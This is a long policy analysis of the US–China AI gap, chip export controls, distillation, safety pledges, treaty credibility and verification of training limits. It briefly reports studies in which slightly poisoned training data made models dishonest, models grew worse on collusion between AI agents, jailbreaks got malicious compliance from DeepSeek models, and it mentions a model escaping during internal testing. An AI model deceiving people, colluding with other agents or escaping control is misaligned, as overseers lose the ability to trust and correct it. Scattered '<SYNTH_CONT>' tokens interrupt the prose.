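The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publishes the most careful estimates. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind the best American models. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested.

CAISI used a method from psychological testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ:

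chance of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The estimate of an eight-month American lead comes from matching V4 Pro with GPT-5, an older American model of similar ability.

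The results varied widely between tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
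| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were only two months old. Developers can prepare a model for well-known tests, and the questions sometimes leak into training data. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public, so V4 Pro's poor scores on them are more informative than its good scores in mathematics. CAISI also committed to its set of tests in advance.

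CAISI's method gives each model a single ability score, which assumes that the same tasks are hard for all models, and V4 Pro's results don't fit that assumption well. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls and so has an interest in whether they appear to work.

The gap was smaller by June, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched an American model from six months earlier in overall ability and one from four months earlier in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

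Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In early 2026, it put the best open-weight models from any country four months behind the best closed ones. The gap was eight points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart. A gap of about eight points can therefore mean four months or eight, depending on which models are compared.

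Percentages are even less reliable. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese models' performance gap had fallen from 9% in May to 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. But a percentage gap shrinks when a test becomes too easy. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro scored 3% below GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics and 42% below it on abstract puzzles.

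### Kimi and the autumn of 2026

How Kimi K3 compares with the best American models depends on the test. On the 35 tests that Moonshot published, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). A week after its release, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind in hacking. One test asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

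The two institutes called these results preliminary and based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability only on the Chrome test. Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The model was well behind the frontier but could already break into a small, poorly defended network.

Moonshot closed much of this gap within about three months. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company's next model raised Moonshot's score on an independent index of hacking skill from 41% to 64%. Kimi K3.1 Pro also earned a rating of 1,846 on a test of professional work, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 1,866. It was much weaker in scientific computing, scoring 38.1 by Moonshot's own figures, against 63.3 for Opus 5.5 and 68.1 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

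The testing company Artificial Analysis rated both Kimi models but kept changing its index. Its *Kimi K3* (2026) gave that model 57 points in July, but by October the same model had 44 on a newer version. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranked the successor fourth in the world with 55 points. On version 5 of the index, the successor had 46 points and Opus 5.5 led with 58. Only the 12-point difference within that version indicates the size of the gap, and American developers have released newer models since.

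EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) described a different index, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind an unnamed American model. The article gave little detail about the method, so this is weaker evidence than CAISI's. Together, the measurements suggest that the best public Chinese models were three to eight months behind during 2026. The lag was shortest in everyday coding and office work, and longest on unfamiliar problems and scientific computing.

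China also has many companies near the frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counted three American frontier developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns in the lead. American restrictions that cripple one Chinese company may therefore do little to widen the American lead. But the Chinese companies must share a limited supply of chips.

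### Unreleased models and compute

All these comparisons start from release dates. If an American company finished a model four months before selling it, its real lead was four months longer than these comparisons show. Claude Mythos gives some idea of the difference, because Anthropic restricted access to it but let CAISI test it. On the Chrome test, the preview version of Mythos scored 57%, Opus 4.8 scored 38% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed Mythos by about twice as much as it trailed Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy.

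Chinese companies may start holding models back too. EconoTimes reported on a document attributed to DeepSeek that would set conditions for publishing a model's weights, based on how the model compares with the strongest open model and with frontier systems elsewhere. If American and Chinese companies keep their best models private, outsiders will know less about the gap between them at a time when it matters more.

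The American lead in compute is larger and easier to see. By estimates from early 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's known AI clusters and China about 15%. Compute determines how many experiments a developer can run, how large its next model can be, and how many customers or AI agents it can serve.

Much of this advantage doesn't show up in benchmark scores, because a model can make up for weaker ability by working longer. Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task on a test of office work and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. Kimi K3.1 Pro produced 150 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis's index, against a median of 87 million. A country with few chips can run a model this way for a test, but has more trouble doing so for millions of users or for thousands of copies doing AI research.

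### What DeepSeek showed about export controls

The first American controls, from October 2022, covered chips that combined fast calculation with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the H800's connections to make it legal to sell, but kept most of its calculating speed. DeepSeek's engineers wrote code to work around the slow connections, setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication.

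Washington banned sales of the H800 chip to China in October 2023, too late to affect DeepSeek's V3. V3 therefore tested the earlier, badly drawn rule that had allowed those sales, and it showed that good engineers can overcome a limit on one feature of a chip. Controls also work slowly, because chips bought before a ban stay useful for years.

DeepSeek's later models have also been efficient. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found that V4 Pro cost less on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. But V4 Pro was still eight months behind the frontier. Efficiency let DeepSeek offer last year's ability at a low price, which matters a great deal to businesses and to terrorists who want a cheap model, but it did not put China ahead.

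Smuggling makes the effect of the controls harder to judge. In 2025 the think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be enough for many clusters the size of DeepSeek's. Chinese companies could also rent American chips in data centers outside China, because the rules banned them from buying such chips but mostly allowed remote use. A company in Beijing could therefore train a model on computers in Malaysia.

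If Chinese developers used many smuggled and rented chips, a small American lead could mean either that export controls failed, because China got the chips anyway, or that they would work if enforced. Better enforcement would show which is right, though only after a year or two.

### How much comes from American models

Chinese developers may also get help from American models through distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek admitted only to accidental use of such outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek.

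Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's records, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. The effect is also hard to estimate. If each of DeepSeek's exchanges ran to 2,000 tokens, they would amount to 0.002% of the text used to train V3, far too little to teach a model what it knows about the world. But DeepSeek used only about 800,000 samples in a later stage of R1's training, so a modest number of good answers can greatly improve how a model reasons.

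The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weakness in hacking. That would make sense if safeguards on American models had blocked the hacking answers that Kimi K3 would otherwise have learned from. The rapid improvement in Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that any such weakness was easy to fix, whether or not Moonshot had help.

On December 1, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that, for a country thinking of slowing down, the source of Chinese progress matters more than the current gap. They distinguished China's "homegrown capabilities," which come from its own compute, talent and data, from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes. They thought distillation deserved the most attention because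 it probably had a large influence and was relatively easy to reduce.

If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, a six-month American pause would cut an eight-month lead to two months. If a third of their progress depended on new American models, they would make only four months of progress during the pause, leaving a four-month lead. Nobody knows whether the true share is a third. Any slowdown would also take time to appear, because Chinese companies could keep learning from the American models already on sale.

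### From the H20 to rented chips

American policy has changed direction several times since DeepSeek released R1:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington requires a license to sell China the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules. Sales stop. |
| July–August 2025 | Trump allows H20 sales again, and Nvidia agrees to give the government 15% of the revenue. |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Trump allows sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% share for the government. |
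| June 2026 | Washington restricts foreign access to Anthropic's models. |
| November 16, 2026 | The Commerce Department requires licenses for chips going to data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies. |

The H20 calculates slowly but has fast memory, so it is better for running models than for training them. The H200 calculates about six times as fast and does both well. Supporters of selling these chips to China hoped to keep Chinese developers on American chips and to deprive Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, of customers.

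Demand from China was weaker than either side expected. Beijing discouraged companies from buying H20s, citing fears of hidden backdoors. According to Trump, it also held back approval for the H200s that Washington had cleared for sale. Individual companies may still have wanted the chips. But if Beijing expects Washington to change its export policy again, it has good reason to accept slower progress now in exchange for a supply it controls.

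The June order moved the restrictions from chips to models. This matters for distillation because a developer needs access to a model to collect its answers. But people can use false accounts to conceal who they are, as Anthropic alleged they already had, and a ban on foreign access also affects foreigners with no connection to China.

The November rule on rented chips covers exports to data centers that provide "significant volumes" of computing power to companies based in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, added that companies would need licenses to ship chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. Reports differ on when the rule takes effect. Inquisitr's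 *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) said it would take effect in 90 days, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that it took effect on November 19.

ChinaTechNews reported that American officials had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, since 2024 as part of a broader inquiry into the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. It also reported that the administration was divided over how to regulate foreign sales. That division means the rule could be reversed, which makes it risky for either government to build a long-term bargain around it.

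Early forecasts suggest that the rule may matter more than the H200 decision. According to EconoTimes, Z.ai might have to delay its next model, GLM-5.5, from November until 2027, and Moonshot's "release gap" could grow from six months to 12 or more. If those delays happen, they will be the best evidence yet of how much Chinese developers relied on rented American chips.

### What the gap means for an agreement

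A country with a large lead has the most to offer and the least reason to accept limits on itself. If the United States were three years ahead, it could pause without asking China, and Beijing would see any joint limit as a way to keep China behind permanently. If the two countries were level, each would be exposed to the other's mistakes and would have more reason to talk, but each would also fear that one secret training run could put the other ahead.

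A gap of three to eight months is long enough for American officials to want to protect it, but too short for the years of safety research that some experts think a superintelligence would require. Parrack argued that the larger American lead in compute would make a slower pace easier for Washington to accept. Beijing would be more concerned, because an agreement that limited new models but left each side free to add chips would favor the United States.

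The relevant gap also depends on the danger. For terrorism, it is the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the first open-weight model with the same ability, wherever it comes from. For hacking, the British estimate of this gap is four to seven months, which is roughly how long defenders have to repair their systems. A wider American lead over Chinese open models would give them more time, as would an agreement to test models before publishing their weights.

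### Chips for safety

Under the "chips for safety" proposal, the United States would ease chip export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. China has little reason to accept a limit on training runs while it is behind, and access to more chips would give it a reason to do so.

The case for such a trade is stronger if China will eventually make good chips of its own, because American permission to buy Nvidia's is then worth more today than it will be in five years. The United States could sell the chips in installments and stop if China broke its promises. Chinese companies that depended on American chips would also have more to lose from breaking an agreement, and Washington might be able to use the chips to help check compliance.

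But even one installment could be large. The reported limit for each approved buyer is 75,000 H200s. At 40% of their maximum speed, that many chips could perform the calculations for V3's main training run in about 31 hours, compared with 54 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. The United States could not take the chips back, and China could keep using them for years after abandoning its side of the bargain. A safety commitment has to be kept every day, and checking that it is being kept is much harder than checking that chips have been delivered.

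Singer, McGuire and Sheehan all reject offering China chips in exchange for safety measures. Singer's agenda does not need the trade, because both countries gain from better tests without it, and McGuire wants to keep the chip controls as pressure. Sheehan worries that safety work would be half-hearted, which would be a problem even if the American lead were worthless. Once Beijing learned that it could get chips this way, it would also have a reason to delay safety measures it would have taken anyway.

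Because China has little interest in the H200, Washington would probably have to offer something Beijing wants more, such as newer chips, chip-making tools or renewed access to rented computing. Those concessions would do the most to close the gap, and American officials would find them the hardest to defend to Congress.

A smaller trade might be easier. The United States could promise not to add new restrictions for a fixed period while the two governments negotiate, much as Xiao Qian has asked. This would concede less than selling chips and would give Beijing some of the predictability it lacks. But every existing loophole would stay open for the whole period, and the companies that rent, resell and smuggle chips would know exactly how long they had to use them.

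## Would each government keep its word?

Any trade of chips for safety would depend on each side believing the other's promises. Americans usually raise this problem about China, but Chinese officials also have reason to doubt the United States, which has reversed its chip rules several times since DeepSeek released R1. The same questions apply to both governments: what safety rules they have at home, whether they can bind their companies, and whether they have kept similar promises.

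### What Chinese developers have promised

In December 2024, a month before it released R1, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compared them with the commitments that sixteen companies, most from outside China, had made at a summit in Seoul that May. The two sets share some wording, and both groups promised to red-team their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal structures for safety.

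The Chinese commitments are more detailed than the Seoul ones on data security and open-source projects but weaker on red lines. In Seoul, each company agreed to identify risks it would not accept and to plan what it would do if a model reached them. A company that signed only the Chinese text could find in testing that a model had a dangerous ability and still release it without clearly breaking its word.

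The commitments came from a think tank under China's industry ministry and an industry alliance that the ministry guides. Singer thought this gave the commitments weight, because earlier recommendations from the same alliance were the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But by Anthropic's count, few leading Chinese developers had published any safety results as of 2025.

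In February 2025 a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they described as China's version of the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and research groups under the industry ministry. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that its main function was to represent China abroad. It did not test models itself, although some of its members did. The association therefore gives American officials someone to talk to, but it has no evident power over DeepSeek.

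### What Chinese tests have found

Shanghai AI Lab, one of China's leading research institutes, has done the most extensive public testing for extreme risks. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) covers 18 Chinese and Western models, including versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The researchers sorted the results into a green zone for routine release, a yellow zone for models that need stronger safeguards, and a red zone in which the developer should suspend development or release.

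The researchers put no model in the red zone. None reached the yellow zone for hacking or uncontrolled AI research, but most did for persuasion and manipulation. They could not rule out that most models also belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. They found that newer models had gradually become less safe in hacking, persuasion and collusion between AI agents.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the same report in February to cover 13 newer models. They found that training a model on data that was only 1% to 5% bad could make it dishonest across many subjects. In hacking exercises, models solved easy and medium problems but failed when they had to plan many steps ahead. Within months, however, Kimi K3 had completed a simulated attack on a company network.

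These reports show that Chinese scientists can look for the dangers that worry American scientists and will publish unwelcome results. But the researchers tested models that were already available, and their yellow ratings did not oblige any developer to add safeguards.

DeepSeek has done worse on tests of its safeguards. CAISI found that an updated R1 complied with most malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance later reported a similar weakness in a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Attacks on it succeeded 11.67% of the time without jailbreaks and 45.33% with them, while the rates for Claude models were consistently negligible. The American and Chinese teams used different tests, so their results can't be compared to determine whether DeepSeek improved, but the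 Chinese result makes it hard to dismiss the American one as propaganda against a competitor.

Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, has been more careful. In November 2026 its staff and the Beijing safety organization Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which recommended that developers judge an open model by the most dangerous version a well-equipped attacker could make from it, and suspend its release if it crosses a red line. The paper also described how Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners examined the model first, other users then got access through Z.ai's own service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

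This is the best evidence so far that a leading Chinese company will delay publishing weights for safety reasons. But Z.ai helped write the account and decided for itself when the model was safe enough. Nothing obliges Moonshot or DeepSeek to do the same.

### China's unfinished AI law

On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) noted that China still had no national law specifically on AI. In March, the justice minister had promised faster work on AI legislation, and in July the planning agency had promised to speed up the law, according to TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site.

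Wang also said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. A duty to disclose incidents would matter to the United States because Beijing cannot warn Washington about accidents that Chinese companies hide from Beijing. Whether the duty covers a model that escapes during internal testing will depend on its wording. Phoenix's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026) reported that companies would get transition periods and "regulatory sandboxes," where they can try out products under lighter supervision.

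China has binding rules on AI services offered to the public, and technical standards. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes a framework from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, that has a special tier for models trained with around 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek's V3 used about a thirtieth of that, so a threshold based on compute alone would not have covered it.

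The Chinese government can make its companies comply when it wants to. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's public share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. No American agency could halt a training run that quickly on safety grounds. But China's leaders might not use this power against a company that was helping the country catch up with the United States. Singer and colleagues judged that the leaders' immediate priority was economic growth.

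### The White House Accord

The United States has no binding federal safety limits on frontier models. Its main national safety arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI on September 29, 2026, four days after Xi's state visit ended. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

Trump called the one-page document "morally binding," according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and refers vaguely to future laws. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start." Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super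 intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

In early December, the companies set dates for these promises. Each agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by January 31, 2027, and aim to have a committee of independent board members meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time and still release new models before the first audit is finished.

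Events at OpenAI show why outside checks matter. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models broke into other organizations' systems. If that report is right, people at the company already saw the danger, and an internal team without the power to stop a project would not have helped.

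American companies have also made promises like these before. Fifteen of them accepted voluntary commitments under Biden in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Those commitments already included outside testing before release. Biden went further with an executive order in October 2023 that required developers to report their largest training runs to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

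In a June 2026 executive order, Trump told federal agencies to design a system in which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. GCSP noted that participation is voluntary and that the order rejects mandatory licensing. State governments have been stricter. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including the theft of model weights and loss of control, and New York's law sets a reporting deadline of about 72 hours. States can penalize companies under these laws, but they cannot negotiate an AI treaty with China.

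### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They can then call company executives to testify, demand documents and decide which bills come to a vote. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two thirds of each house, so any major AI law will probably need his consent or many Republican votes.

One possible starting point is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. GCSP reported that it would use a compute threshold to identify the most powerful models. The superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar proposed would go much further, and Trump is less likely to sign it.

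A law that required tests of AI models and let an agency block dangerous ones would make American promises to China more believable. Courts could enforce it, and the next president could not cancel it on the first day in office. It would also protect Americans if China did nothing. But Congress could also make an agreement harder, for instance by forbidding chip sales that a president had offered Beijing. Democrats do not reliably favor a deal, as Senator Blumenthal's warning about theft showed.

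### How each country makes and leaves agreements

An American president can make an international agreement in several ways, and the easier ones are generally easier to undo:

| Form | Approval in the United States | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators voting | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | President George W. Bush withdrew in 2002 after giving six months' notice |
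| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in both houses | Interim limits on long-range missiles, 1972 | It was meant to last five years, until a fuller agreement replaced it |
| Executive agreement | The president alone | Paris climate agreement, which Obama joined in 2016 | Trump left, Biden rejoined and Trump left again |
| Political commitment | The president alone | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Trump left in 2018 |

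A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate if all 100 senators vote. The Senate approved the New START nuclear treaty with Russia by 71 to 26 in 2010, but in 1999 it rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests, with only 48 votes in favor. An AI treaty would need votes from both parties. An executive agreement avoids the Senate vote, but a US arms control law bars the president from limiting the armed forces in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. A serious restriction on military AI might count as such a limit.

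Even if the Senate approved a treaty, companies might not have to obey it until Congress passed a law to carry it out. A president could also leave the treaty without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. But a treaty that won 67 votes in the Senate would have support in both parties, so a later president would be less likely to abandon it.

The Paris and Iran agreements are the precedents most likely to worry Beijing. Obama and Xi formally joined the Paris agreement together in September 2016, and nine months later Trump announced that the United States would leave. Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement after international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits. Both withdrawals were open, but if China had given up something valuable, such as a large training run, in return for an American promise, an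 open withdrawal two years later would hurt it almost as much as secret cheating.

In China, the top leaders of the Communist Party decide whether to make and keep international agreements. The legislature's standing committee ratifies important treaties, but it does not check the leadership independently, as the Senate can check a president. Xi has no term limit, so a promise he cares about could outlast several American presidents. But that promise would depend heavily on him, and his government can change course without much warning. In December 2022, it dropped most of its strict COVID controls within weeks, after defending them for almost three years.

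Outsiders can see little of how China makes these decisions. Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and still could not establish the exact relationship between the Chinese government and the safety association that represents China abroad. American decisions leak to newspapers, and congressional committees can investigate them, so a secret American breach would probably come out sooner than a Chinese one. However, an American president is more likely to leave an agreement openly.

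### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

On September 25, 2015, Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. This is the closest precedent for a promise between the two countries about software that outsiders cannot easily see. It was a political commitment made under US pressure. The United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in May 2014 and was preparing sanctions before Xi's visit.

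In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that known break-ins by groups it linked to China had fallen by about 90% over two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and FireEye also credited the indictments, public exposure of the hackers and Xi's reorganization of the military. Some of the apparent drop may have occurred because hackers got better at avoiding detection.

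Another American company, CrowdStrike, saw less restraint. It reported that hackers it tied to the Chinese government tried to break into seven technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the pledge, starting the next day. CrowdStrike said it blocked them, so it could not prove what they meant to steal or for whom.

By 2018 American officials no longer thought China was complying. In November of that year, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two men with working with China's Ministry of State Security to steal data from companies around the world. Prosecutors said one of the campaigns began in about 2014, which would mean some of the theft continued throughout the supposed lull. China denied the charges.

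Most likely, the pledge and the threat of American sanctions together led Beijing to reduce commercial hacking for a year or two, mainly by the military, and Chinese intelligence agencies then did more of it as relations worsened.

The wording also made the pledge easy to evade. It covered only theft meant to give companies a commercial advantage, not ordinary spying, which both countries continued. If Chinese hackers stole the weights of an American frontier model, Beijing could say the theft was for national security, even if a Chinese company later used the model. The promise Bessent described, to involve humans in "major" military actions, leaves a similar loophole, because either side could say that an action wasn't major.

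The precedent is less useful for judging other kinds of AI agreement. In 2015 China gave up a profitable activity and got little in return beyond avoiding sanctions, while the United States maintained that it did not steal secrets for its companies anyway. Testing models for biological weapons is different because a government that secretly stops testing endangers its own population. The hacking precedent is a stronger warning about limits on training, which would require each side to keep giving up something it wanted.

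### The secret Soviet weapons program

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention even though the treaty was legally binding. Soon after signing it in 1972, Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons program and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that officially made vaccines and medicines. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

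In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, an explanation that some American scientists found plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

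The convention let other countries complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed President Richard Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was ending its own program. In terms of the assurance game, they cheated partly because they assumed that their rival was cheating too.

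A company that trains a forbidden AI model may use the same buildings, staff and chips as one that trains a permitted model, much as Biopreparat's weapons work resembled vaccine research. An accident like the one in Sverdlovsk could also happen in a secret AI project, and the government responsible would then have to choose between warning its rival and hiding its breach. It would be unwise to rely on an incident channel in that situation.

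The Soviet case does not show that China would cheat on an AI treaty. China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, and although American officials have repeatedly questioned its compliance, they have not published proof of a program like the Soviet one. Soviet leaders also thought they could control their weapons. A government would be as tempted to build a forbidden AI system only if it were as confident that its scientists could control it.

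The United States is partly responsible for the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of inspections. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft protocol that would have let inspectors visit laboratories, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would put the secrets of drug companies and American biological defense at risk. American AI companies and the Pentagon would have similar objections to Chinese inspectors in their data centers.

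## Could cheating be detected?

A large training run is harder to hide than the Soviet biological weapons program was. It takes thousands of expensive chips, as much electricity as a small town uses, and cooling equipment. Most verification plans therefore start with the chips. Developers also need data and algorithms, but those fit on a drive that anyone could carry out of a building.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into four checks. Inspectors need to know whether developers describe their work accurately, whether that work follows the rules, whether known data centers are also being used for undeclared work, and whether any data centers are undeclared. A government that wants to cheat will pick the check that is easiest to beat, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check.

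### DeepSeek-V3 as a test case

Suppose a treaty limits the size of training runs. V3's main run used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above a limit of 10²⁴ and below one of 10²⁵. Treaty drafts have proposed both. But the estimate relies on DeepSeek's own figures for parameters and tokens. Inspectors who doubted them could start from the hardware instead. An H800 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. If 35% of that capacity goes into useful work, DeepSeek's cluster manages:

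2,048 chips × 990 trillion × 0.35 ≈ 7.1 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

At that rate it passes 10²⁴ operations in about 16 days and finishes V3's main run in 54. The 35% is calculated from DeepSeek's reported chip-hours. If the company had declared only half as many tokens, its chips would have appeared to run at about 17% of peak speed, and inspectors could have asked what else the chips were being used for. Inspectors would also need to know the numerical precision, because V3 did much of its work in 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chip's speed.

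The same arithmetic works for clusters of other sizes:

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | What the site looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Almost 6 years | 57 years | Two servers |
| 100 | 11 months | 9 years | A 12-meter shipping container |
| 1,000 | 33 days | 11 months | A building with cooling units like a hotel's |
| 2,048 | 16 days | 5 months | DeepSeek's cluster |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 33 days | A 10-megawatt site with a large cooling plant |

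(MIRI's figure of two years for 16 chips to reach 10²⁴ assumes that each chip does nearly three times as much useful work.)

The table shows why proposals call for governments to register clusters as well as training runs. Under MIRI's draft, governments would update their chip registers every 90 days, and in that time a cluster like DeepSeek's could pass 10²⁴ five times. Inspectors can't detect a training run before it starts, and it may end before they visit, but the chips stay in place for years. If governments register every cluster above 16 chips, any single cluster small enough to be exempt would take a long time to break the limit.

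### Counting the chips

New chips are easier to count than existing ones. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argued in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data center. If that failed, governments could halt production, since there are so few plants to close. China's efforts to make its own chips complicate this plan, because inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

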